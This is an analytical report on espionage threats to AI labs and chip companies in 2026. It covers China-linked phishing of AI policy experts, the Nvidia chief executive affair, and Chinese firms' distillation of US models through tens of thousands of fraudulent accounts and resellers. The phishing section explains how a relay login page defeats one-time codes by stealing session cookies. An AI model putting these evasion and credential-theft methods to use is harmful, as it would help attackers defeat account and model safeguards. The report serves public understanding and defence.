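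The best evidence about Anthropic's security is its own admission, since a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness. According to Mehta, Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. RAND's third level includes protection against insiders, so the admission is consistent with a rating just below it.

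A break-in at an AI lab could do more harm now than when the first one happened. In 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was asked whether it could be hugely harmful for someone else to own the company's latest technology, and answered "No, probably not". In December 2026 the US National Security Agency called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. An unpublished discovery of this kind is research know-how, and a thief might need only a document to use it. A lab's RAND level doesn't measure how well it protects its documents.

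Rosen says the labs could improve their security by isolating their systems from outside networks, controlling their supply chains more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Each of these measures would slow research. No lab wants to be the first to stop its scientists from reading one another's code, because it would then make progress more slowly than its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the labs to do much more. A requirement would at least delay all the American labs equally.

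The labs are also hiring people who know how spies work. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence on state threats, said that foreign spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the labs' hiring suggests that they agree.

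### The breaches at the CIA and FBI

Even organisations with far more experience of keeping secrets than AI labs struggle to keep hackers out. On the same day as the Financial Times report, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably broken into several US government networks, including systems used by the CIA and the FBI. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US officials had found the breach of an intelligence system by November and have since become more confident that China was responsible. Some officials and experts thought the same kind of hackers had probably also breached the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center.

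The hackers used Artex, a tool that automates much of an attack with the help of outside AI models. A Chinese engineer released it for defenders in the summer of 2026 and withdrew the public code in October, but copies still circulate. Anyone could have used a copy, so the use of Artex is poor evidence of who was responsible. Microsoft has linked the tool to Chinese state-aligned groups, but the attribution of these breaches relies mainly on officials whose evidence is secret. China routinely denies such accusations.

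It is unclear how serious the breaches were. A headline in The Jerusalem Post called the CIA and FBI systems classified, but the Reuters story beneath it called the networks only sensitive. Police across the country use the National Crime Information Center database to look up wanted people and stolen property, so it has a great many users and few secrets about national strategy. Intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive plans on separate systems that few people can enter, and there is no public evidence that the hackers reached them.

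Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes offensive hacking tools, said attackers who use AI in this way gain speed but lose stealth and depth. An intelligence service that wants to follow a rival's plans for months would prefer a stealthy break-in like the one at NXP, where hackers stayed for more than two years. The breaches that officials discovered in 2026 may therefore be the less stealthy ones.

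If a lab and the US government planned something together, such as the sabotage of foreign data centres, both would keep records of it, and a rival could steal the plan by hacking either one. If each had a one in five chance of losing the plan to hackers before acting on it, and the two risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them lost it would be 36%. The real figures are unknown, but sharing a plan with an agency increases the risk of a leak, however good the agency's security is.

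## Phishing of people who know about AI policy

A lab's plans can also reach people who work for neither the lab nor the government, such as lawyers, former officials and think tank researchers. On 1 October 2026, Proofpoint reported in *Hallucinating Credibility* that hackers it links to China had been sending phishing emails to experts on AI policy, impersonating people the experts were likely to trust. Proofpoint calls the group TA419. Fewer than ten people, at a handful of think tanks, universities and law firms, received the emails about AI.

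### The false invitations

In February 2026 the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military integration of Claude, according to *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* (Woollacott, 2026). From 8 July they posed as Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House's science and technology office, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who once worked at the State Department. They invited experts to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate committee's report on AI export controls (Mascellino, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*).

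The first email contained nothing harmful, so a security filter was unlikely to block it. People who replied received a link, which took them through several other addresses to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The page displayed a fake browser window that asked them to log in to their Microsoft account.

TA419's fake login page could give the hackers access even to accounts that required a one-time code as well as a password. It immediately passed whatever the victim typed, including the code, to Microsoft's real servers. Microsoft then issued a session cookie, a small piece of data that lets a website recognise someone who has already logged in. With a copy of the cookie, the hackers could use the account without logging in again. Mascellino reports that they built the page from a free kit and added their own software, which tracked each victim's progress and ticked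 "Keep me signed in" to make the access last longer.

Some of the later emails carried malicious files instead, according to Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*.

*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews, identifies one of the targets as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a centre on media, technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler recalls that the message from "Parker" felt "slightly, nebulously off". He asked other people in the field and learned that the sender was an impostor. The real Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message in early July.

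Engler did roughly what Proofpoint advises, which is to check an unexpected approach through a separate channel. Proofpoint also recommends logging in with passkeys, which work only on the genuine site, so a fake page has no login details to pass on. A passkey would have protected even someone who believed the invitation.

### The evidence against China

Proofpoint linked TA419 to China by its malware, servers and choice of targets. The first two are hard for an outsider to weigh, since Chinese hacking groups share software and anyone can rent a server. The free kit behind the login page doesn't help with attribution, because anyone could have downloaded it.

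The group's targets are better evidence that it is linked to China. According to Mascellino, it had been phishing staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. China has the strongest reason to monitor American export controls on AI, because it is the main country they are meant to restrain, though several other governments would also like to read those people's email. However, Proofpoint uses the targets both to link the group to China and to infer what China wanted. If the hackers worked for someone else, the first conclusion would be wrong and the second would lose its support.

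China's embassy in Washington did not immediately reply to Reuters. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking, but it would make such general denials whether or not the accusations were true.

Proofpoint has been more specific about the hackers behind a similar campaign in 2025. They impersonated John Moolenaar, the chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, in emails to people involved in US-China trade talks. The recipients included US agencies, business groups, Washington law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025). The news site SecurityWeek reports that Proofpoint calls the group TA415 and says it operates as Chengdu 404 Network Technology, a private contractor to the Chinese government. No such organization has been publicly named for TA419, which Proofpoint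 describes only as "China-aligned", a weaker term than the "state-sponsored" it used for the three groups that phished Taiwan's chip industry.

### Whether anyone fell for it

It is not publicly known whether the hackers got into any mailbox. InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account in Ukrainian, reports that analysts had found no confirmed break-in or leak but that the campaign might be larger than it appeared. This is only mildly reassuring, because an email security company can see a message arrive, but the victim's employer or Microsoft would have better records of what happened to the account afterwards.

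A small campaign can still succeed. If nine people received the emails and each had a one in ten chance of logging in on the fake page, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. If each had a one in 50 chance, it would be 17%. Policy experts are probably more careful than most people, but the hackers put more work into these emails than most phishers do.

Proofpoint declined to name the targets, so it is hard to ask their employers what they found. It is also unclear how long the February email went unnoticed. The public learned of it nearly eight months later, by which time the hackers had switched to two other identities.

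### Policy or technology

Proofpoint told Reuters that the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Stan leaves out "alone", which turns a cautious judgement into a claim that the hackers did not want technology.

The main reason to think TA419 was interested in policy is that its targets worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Such people rarely have chip designs or a lab's code. Before it turned to AI, TA419 had pursued specialists in defence, national security, energy and foreign policy, so the new targets look like an extension of its usual work. Mascellino reports Proofpoint's view that the campaigns probably help Chinese intelligence follow how American AI policy is developing while the two countries argue over export controls and distillation.

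The subjects of the emails are weaker evidence, because a phisher picks a subject that the recipient will answer, which need not be what the phisher wants to know. A law firm may hold its clients' technical documents as well as its advice on regulation, and one stolen login could expose both. TA419 has also targeted defence contractors, which have technology worth stealing. Proofpoint could also have missed emails that the group sent to engineers at companies that are not its customers.

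Still, policy was probably the main aim of the AI emails. Hackers who wanted technology had better targets, such as the OpenAI employees whom SweetSpecter's operators phished in 2024. Advance knowledge of policy is also valuable. If a Chinese company learned in March that Washington would ban sales of a certain chip in May, it could spend two months buying as many as possible.

### What an outside adviser can give away

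An adviser's emails could reveal what a lab's leaders plan to do, because it is hard to give useful advice on a plan without knowing it. The chip designs that Ding took from Google would not reveal this.

If the lab in the sabotage example asked an outside law firm whether a private company may help the government disable computers in another country, a hacker who read only the question could guess most of the plan. Other emails and records would reveal less but could still be useful, such as an email asking a former official whom to approach at the Pentagon, or a calendar showing a lab's chief executive meeting the same defence officials three times in a week.

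Outside advisers are also likely to be less well protected than the lab. A small think tank may have no security staff, and an adviser to several organisations may read messages from all of them on one laptop. The lab cannot monitor that laptop, so it would probably learn of a theft only if the adviser noticed and was willing to admit it. That could take a very long time.

Spies from several countries, not only China, have targeted policy experts for years. *Chinese cyber actors impersonate house committee chair*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, describes Iranian hackers who pose as journalists or scholars and sometimes invent several people for one conversation. The North Korean group Kimsuky poses as reporters seeking comment. Like the false job applications sent to Taiwanese chip companies, these disguises work because answering strangers is part of the target's job. Other hackers disguise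 malware as the kind of document experts normally read. Between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026, a China-linked group called Mustang Panda sent out files that looked like American diplomatic summaries or policy documents, according to Axios' *Chinese phishers impersonate U.S. policy briefings* (2026). Opening the file was enough to infect the computer.

As with the chip-industry analysts, one stolen mailbox can make the next theft easier. Engler would have had much less reason to check a message if it had come from the real account of someone he knew and continued an old exchange. Attackers could use this method to work their way from a policy analyst to someone who knows a lab's plans, though there is no evidence that TA419 has done so.

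There is also no evidence that any of its known targets knew what labs intended. They were specialists in government policy, and most people in that field learn labs' plans from public announcements. Parker guessed that the hackers wanted experts to reveal "their AI policy plans", which are different from a lab's plans.

The February email came closest to targeting a lab's plans, but in it the hackers posed as Anthropic and asked the analyst for an opinion. A reply would have revealed Anthropic's plans only if the analyst knew and mentioned them. It matters more that the hackers expected the request to seem normal, because if labs do consult outsiders about military uses of their models, those outsiders' email already contains some of what the labs are considering.

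A lab's plans would also differ less from government policy if the lab and the government acted together. A joint plan to disable foreign data centres would be part of national AI strategy, which some of TA419's targets worked on. Officials might well consult a few trusted experts before approving it.

### The indictment of Di Jin

US prosecutors say one Chinese citizen collected information from similar people in person. On 1 December 2026 a grand jury charged Di Jin with acting as an unregistered agent of the Chinese government and making false statements to federal agents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). Border officers had encountered her at Detroit's airport in September. Prosecutors allege that since about 2022 she had used a Beijing think tank as cover for repeated trips to the United States,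 where she met current or former officials to get information for Chinese intelligence personnel. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese national charged with acting as unregistered foreign agent in US* identifies the agency directing her as the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention AI or say what subjects she asked about.

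These are allegations. Prosecutors could prove the foreign-agent charge without showing that she learned anything secret, because it concerns her failure to notify the US government that she was working for China. If the allegations are true, she kept up her visits for about four years, though the FBI may have been watching her for some of that time. Her alleged cover would also have been harder to detect than TA419's. Engler exposed the false Parker by asking around, but a visitor from a real think tank would probably have passed the same check.

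## The approach to Nvidia's chief executive

Unnamed US officials suspect that another Chinese citizen, the businesswoman Alice Huang, gathered information in person from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. The two are not related. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models, and its chief executive would be a much more prominent target than Di Jin's alleged contacts. The allegation is unproven, and prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang. If it is true, a foreign intelligence service tried both to learn a technology company leader's plans and to change them.

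### The confirmed facts

Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company* is an email that Jensen Huang sent to staff on 8 November 2026. He admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife, but did not say with whom. He also promised to cooperate with an investigation that the board had just opened. According to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026), he told members of Congress on 1 December that, in his view, the Chinese woman he had been involved with was not a spy.

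Nvidia's board is investigating reports that its chief executive was, in the company's words, "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". A committee of independent directors oversees the investigation. On 10 November, Nvidia announced that the independent directors had hired Joon Kim, a former acting US Attorney in New York, and his law firm to carry it out.

Alice Huang knew Jensen Huang through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out the computing power of Nvidia chips in data centres in South-East Asia. Megaspeed began as a subsidiary of a Chinese video-game developer, according to *The mysterious woman at the center of Nvidia's Chinese spy scandal* (Scribner, 2026). The subsidiary became Megaspeed in March 2023, with Alice Huang as managing director and her own company as sole owner. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner that year and went on to sell it more than $4.8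 billion of chips. Megaspeed's assets were $75 in 2022 and nearly $3 billion in 2024, according to Singapore government records cited in *Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026).

It is unclear how long she ran the company. A firm called Swiftdata bought Megaspeed in November 2023, and she resigned soon afterwards, but employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept leading it. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. While she ran one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region, she had an ordinary reason to meet Nvidia's chief executive. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that they were in "sporadic" contact from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. Business with Megaspeed may not explain the last year of that contact, though a personal relationship could.

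### What anonymous officials told reporters

The New York Times first reported the suspicions on 29 October 2026 and added details the following week. TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* summarises the second report. A memo that circulated among senior US policymakers in the spring said China's Ministry of State Security had recruited the businesswoman, Alice Huang, to learn about American AI chips and possibly to persuade Jensen Huang to push for China to get Nvidia's most advanced processors. US intelligence agencies had kept her under electronic surveillance for at least a year. Officials told President Trump about her relationship with Jensen Huang in 2025, but he chose not to act.

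According to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026), an explainer carried by ChinaTechNews, the Times reported on 22 November that she was in contact from 2025 until late 2026 with an official linked to the ministry.

All of this is evidence of the third grade, claims reported from anonymous officials. It is somewhat stronger than most such claims, because agencies that had watched her for a year probably had evidence beyond her social circle. But the public has seen neither the memo nor the intercepts. Even if the memo is accurate about what the ministry wanted from her, it would not show that she delivered it. Scribner notes that it is unclear what, if anything, she gave Beijing, or whether she learned anything useful from Jensen Huang.

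The reported dates suggest that the ministry might not have planned the relationship. She was in touch with Jensen Huang from late 2023, and they were photographed together in Taipei in 2024, but her reported contact with the ministry's official began only in 2025. If there was no earlier contact, the ministry found someone who already had access to him. It could have found her easily, since people in China's data-centre industry reportedly called her "Jensen's personal assistant". A company that checked her background in 2023 might have found nothing wrong.

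Tatlow and Feng find Megaspeed's money hard to reconcile with a competent spying operation, because assets that grow about 40 million times in two years attract attention. But if the ministry recruited her only in 2025, it had no part in planning that growth. Large purchases also help a customer get a meeting with Nvidia's chief executive.

### A commercial explanation

Business motives could explain most of what she is known to have done, without any involvement by an intelligence service. US rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips abroad, and TechSpot reports that Megaspeed rented computing capacity to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Anyone in that business would want good relations with Nvidia. She also attended industry conferences and private dinners for executives, and knew the leaders of Gigabyte, which builds computers with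 Nvidia's chips.

The commercial explanation doesn't account for the reported contact with the ministry's official, but contact does not prove recruitment. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes Chinese national security laws as forcing every Chinese citizen to comply with the Communist Party's demands. If that is right, an executive who dealt in restricted chips might have had to answer an official's questions without agreeing to spy. The contact would then be weaker evidence that she was an agent. The difference would hardly matter to Nvidia, though, because she could have passed on what she knew in either case.

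### The denials

When the first report appeared, Jensen Huang said that his dealings with Alice Huang had related to Megaspeed and were "completely normal". He also said that Nvidia had checked Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one" (*Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026), and that the US government had not told him of its suspicions about her. Ten days later he admitted an affair. If the affair was with her, his first account was incomplete, though people hide affairs for reasons that have nothing to do with espionage.

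On 1 December Huang told Congress that he had never provided confidential or sensitive information to her, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. She could still have obtained some without his providing it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority says that at least once, in China, she had unmonitored access to his devices, including a smartphone and a PC that held sensitive business information. It did not say how long she had them, whether they were locked or whether she looked at anything.

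He could also be mistaken in good faith. A chief executive who had given something away in conversation without noticing might sincerely deny it, just as one who had given nothing away would, so his belief that she was not a spy is poor evidence either way.

The board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, but it said this on the day it announced its investigation, so the statement was an initial assumption rather than a finding.

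Beijing called the allegation a "smear". Alice Huang has not commented since the news of the affair, and accounts differ on where she is. The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) cites one source who said she was living in Beijing and that security officials knew. Those officials might be protecting an agent, but they would probably also keep track of any citizen at the centre of a dispute with Washington.

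Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, questioned whether there was a motive. He said that customers do not ask Nvidia to press Washington on chip exports, and that Beijing had "strictly limited imports" of its data-centre products while promoting Chinese alternatives. It would be odd for China to recruit someone to obtain chips that it was turning away. But different parts of a government can want different things, and a country that limits imports now may want the option of buying later. Rizzo's argument is a reasonable objection to the claim about influence, but not to the claim that the ministry wanted to learn about the chips. A government promoting its own chipmakers would have good reason to study Nvidia's chips.

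### The investigations by early December 2026

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia announced his resignation that day but gave no reason, according to the Daily Pioneer's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. The board turned down his offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that President Trump had called for the reinstatement and took credit for it. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said.

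Nvidia said its board was confident that Jensen Huang's return posed no national security risk, based on input from senior US officials. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that officials had no evidence Huang had broken the law and saw no security risk in his return. This assurance carries some weight because the attorney general can presumably see surveillance that the board cannot. But it reached the public through a president who is close to Huang and wanted him back. The lack of evidence that Huang broke the law also does little to rule out espionage, because being a spy's target is not a crime. Nvidia says the committee will complete its investigation.

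Congress has pressed Jensen Huang harder. On 4 December two House committee chairmen, including John Moolenaar, whom hackers had impersonated in 2025, released the transcript of Huang's sworn interview and accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. Huang had testified that he knew nothing of the Ministry of State Security and that nobody had given him a "defense briefing", apparently a warning about foreign spies. He also could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or Alice Huang, or why it had stopped selling to the company. The chairmen used the release to call for new export-control legislation, so they had reason to choose unflattering excerpts. The chief executive of a company that size might well leave such checks to others, and Huang testified that they were the responsibility of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, whom the Foreign Affairs Committee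 planned to interview the next day.

Governments are also investigating Megaspeed's chips. Singapore's police began looking into the company in October 2025. The US Commerce Department led an inquiry that later went to the Justice Department. On the day Jensen Huang returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and its affiliates on its Entity List, so American firms need a licence to export certain technologies to them. On 8 December, Holt (2026) reported in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed* that the Justice Department had charged an executive over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

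The chip cases could all succeed without proving any espionage. The Financial Times reported that smuggled chips sold in China for several times their original price, so profit alone could explain the smuggling. Holt also reported that Alice Huang was not the only Megaspeed executive in contact with China's spy agency. That suggests the agency was interested in the company as well as in her relationship with Jensen Huang, but it could also mean that such contact is routine for Chinese executives in this business.

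### Plans that exist only in conversation

Leaders often think over and discuss their plans for weeks before anyone writes them down. Someone close to Nvidia's chief executive might learn how hard he meant to lobby Washington, which customers would get scarce chips first, or what he would sell to China if the rules changed.

Some of this would also reveal the plans of AI labs. Nvidia sells chips to many AI companies and has invested in some of them, so its chief executive probably knows roughly how much computing power the leading labs will have in a year or two. A spy could learn that from him without targeting the labs themselves.

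Leaks in conversation are very hard to investigate. Kim's team can search devices and messages, and might find out whether anyone copied files from a laptop, but it has to rely on two people's memories for what they said over dinner. One of them is apparently in China, and the other told Congress that there was a good deal he could not recall. The team might therefore find no evidence of a spoken leak even if there was one.

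A leader can also reveal a secret without mentioning it. In the sabotage example, the head of a US lab who knew that an attack on Chinese data centres was coming would probably avoid being in China when it happened. Suppose a friend thinks there is a 5% chance that an attack is planned for next month, and knows that the leader normally cancels 10% of trips to China but would cancel 80% if an attack were due. If the leader cancels, the friend should raise the estimate to about 30%. The cancellation would give a rival reason to prepare, even if the leader never spoke about the attack.

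An insider could obtain similar secrets by recording executives' meetings, and could learn of a plan the day they first discussed it. TechSpot has also reported that an OpenAI employee was arrested for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. A competitor or a disgruntled employee could want the same recordings, so the allegation is not evidence that a foreign government was involved.

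### Influence over a leader

Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, told the New York Times that the Ministry of State Security is interested in technical specifications and also "in shaping decision-making". He described Jensen Huang as someone "you'd want to influence because he wields a lot of power".

It would be very hard to tell whether anyone had succeeded in influencing Jensen Huang. He had spent years urging Washington to let Nvidia sell more of its technology in China, and the company had billions of dollars at stake. If Alice Huang encouraged him, she was encouraging what he already wanted to do. Investigators could compare his statements before and after he met her, but a small change in emphasis would have many possible causes, including pressure from shareholders.

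A lab's leader is probably most open to influence while a plan is still undecided. A trusted friend might argue that a foreign competitor is further behind than it looks, so there is no hurry, or that a rival government would see a certain step as an act of war. Either claim could be true, and the friend might believe it. If the leader then delays or drops the plan, the rival benefits without learning any secret. Tighter secrecy could make this worse, because a leader who can discuss a plan with only five colleagues hears fewer objections to the friend's argument.

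Moolenaar asked Jensen Huang whether he had ever thought that Alice Huang and Chinese intelligence could use the relationship as leverage over him. Any secret a leader badly wants to keep, such as an affair, a debt or an illness, creates that risk. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened Jensen Huang, and his admission has removed most of the leverage, since nobody can threaten to reveal what he has already told his staff.

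### Who can check on a chief executive

Google's security staff could question Ding, inspect his laptop and cut off his access, but employees would find it much harder to do that to the person who runs their company. Nvidia had neither a board chair nor a head of compliance when its board began its investigation, according to *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was therefore unclear whose job it was to ask the chief executive about his contacts.

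Nvidia has since appointed its first board chair, Harvey Jones, and formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and national security risks. It is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a committee of the board. That reporting line may be the most useful of the changes, because an officer who reported to Jensen Huang would find it awkward to question him about whom he meets socially. A board can require its chief executive to report close foreign contacts and to keep work devices away from them, as official guidance on vetting contacts might suggest. But it cannot monitor his private meetings, so the new officer will still depend largely on what Huang chooses to disclose.

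US intelligence agencies were better placed to notice a problem. If the reports are right, they had watched Alice Huang for at least one of the nearly three years between her first known contact with Jensen Huang and the first press report. Jensen Huang says they never warned him. They may have feared that a warning would reach her and end the surveillance, or been unsure whose side he would take. They could have the same worries about the head of an AI lab, so a lab that wants such a warning might do better to arrange in advance for the agencies to tell a named board member, who could act without alerting the person under suspicion.

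Officials would have more reason to warn a lab if they shared a secret plan with it, since a leak would hurt them too. Even then, someone would have to decide to use the intelligence. Trump reportedly learned of this relationship in 2025, but it became public only when newspapers reported it about a year or more later.

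## Copying AI models through their public interfaces

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, lets a company learn from an AI lab's models without approaching the lab's staff. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. The companies probably did much of what their accusers describe, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese government directed them. Distillation also reveals almost nothing about a lab's plans.

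### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. A company whose own model is bad at arithmetic problems might ask the teacher how far a train will go in five hours if it covers 150 kilometres in two. The teacher answers that 150 divided by 2 is 75 kilometres an hour, and that 75 times 5 is 375 kilometres. The company saves the question and answer, does the same with perhaps 100,000 other problems, then uses a program to check the answers and throws out the wrong ones.

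The company then trains the student on what is left. The student reads each question and predicts the teacher's answer piece by piece. If it gives "75" a 10% chance of coming next, the training program adjusts the student's weights to raise that chance. The program measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability, which is about 2.3 at 10% and 0.1 at 90%. After many examples, the student has learned to work out the speed first, including for trains and distances that were not in the collection.

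In an earlier version, described by Google researchers in 2015, the student model also learned from the probabilities the teacher model assigned to answers it did not output. A public service usually returns only text, so an outsider gets less information from each question.

The teacher model can also score the student model's attempts at a task. The company then trains the student to produce more answers like the ones that scored well.

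### What the student does not get

Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation cannot steal a whole model. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. The student's owner gets neither the teacher's weights nor its training code, and needs a reasonably good model to start with. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, were enough to make much smaller models good at reasoning. But those smaller models came from Alibaba and Meta, which had already trained them on trillions of words.

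It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Toner thinks it helps them at least somewhat but is probably not the main reason they keep up with American labs. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, conceded in an April 2026 memo that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities.

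A delay at the Chinese company Z.AI is some evidence of distillation's value. Z.AI missed its November release date for a new flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to one anonymous person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New US limits on renting chips abroad may delay the model further. If this account is right, Z.AI relied on distillation enough that losing it delayed the model by weeks or months, though the company still released a smaller model in November.

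### The accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI sent its accusation to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026. It said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI and Microsoft had been investigating DeepSeek since shortly after R1's release in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

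Anthropic published more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, steering around politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
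| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, operating a computer | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Account and server data, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. But 150,000 well-chosen answers could still be useful, given what DeepSeek achieved with 800,000.

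Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. All the accounts together averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so most of them may not have looked odd on their own. Anthropic looked for near-identical requests arriving tens of thousands of times from accounts that seemed to act together.

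Anthropic has better evidence in one respect than security companies usually have about hackers, because it could read the requests and see who was paying. DeepSeek's accounts repeatedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. These requests do not prove that anyone trained a model on the responses, but it is hard to see why anyone would want so many of them for any other purpose.

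The totals warrant caution. Anthropic has not released the data, and in the same post it argued for export controls that would hurt the companies it was accusing. Lawfare, a site on national security law, describes a grey market that exists mainly to sell American AI to Chinese customers and, as a by-product, produces conversation logs that can be used for distillation. The 16 million figure therefore depends on how well Anthropic separated the companies' requests from everyone else's.

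Anthropic did not say when the campaigns began, so the time to detection is unknown. It caught MiniMax's while it was still running.

### The US agencies' advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

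News reports called this an allegation of "industrial-scale" theft. In their title and summary, the agencies called the distillation "industrial-scale" and malicious, and accused the companies of violating terms of use.

The agencies said the companies spread requests over several routes, switched automatically when a lab blocked one, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among developers. The agencies advised American labs to share information about suspicious accounts and, when they suspect distillation, to alter their answers subtly to make them less useful for training. A lab that suspected the wrong customer would be selling that customer worse answers without telling them.

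Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They wrote that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek could not have used either by mid-2025, and certainly not for the original R1, though the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone build on the model. These errors and oddities do not undermine the main accusation, which agrees with what the labs had reported, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully.

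The most disputed claim is that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on answers from Claude Fable 5. Kratsios made this claim in July (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The agencies repeated the claim in September, but their passage on Moonshot contains no account numbers or sample requests that an outsider could check.

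### The replies from China

In two replies, the Chinese government denied the accusations in general terms without addressing the accounts or the requests. In July it said that China's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). After the September advisory, its embassy in Washington called the American "hyping" of distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), a reprint of a CNN story. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning spoke of "unfounded accusations".

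Even less is public about the companies' side. The News International reports that DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment on the advisory but published no answer from either.

### Whether distillation is espionage

The first argument for calling this espionage is that it relies on deception. An ordinary customer does not need thousands of false accounts or a reseller that hides the customer's country. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that the Chinese armed forces have bought dozens of systems built on DeepSeek's models, so abilities taken from American models may end up in weapons or surveillance. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found military researchers training their own systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's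 models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

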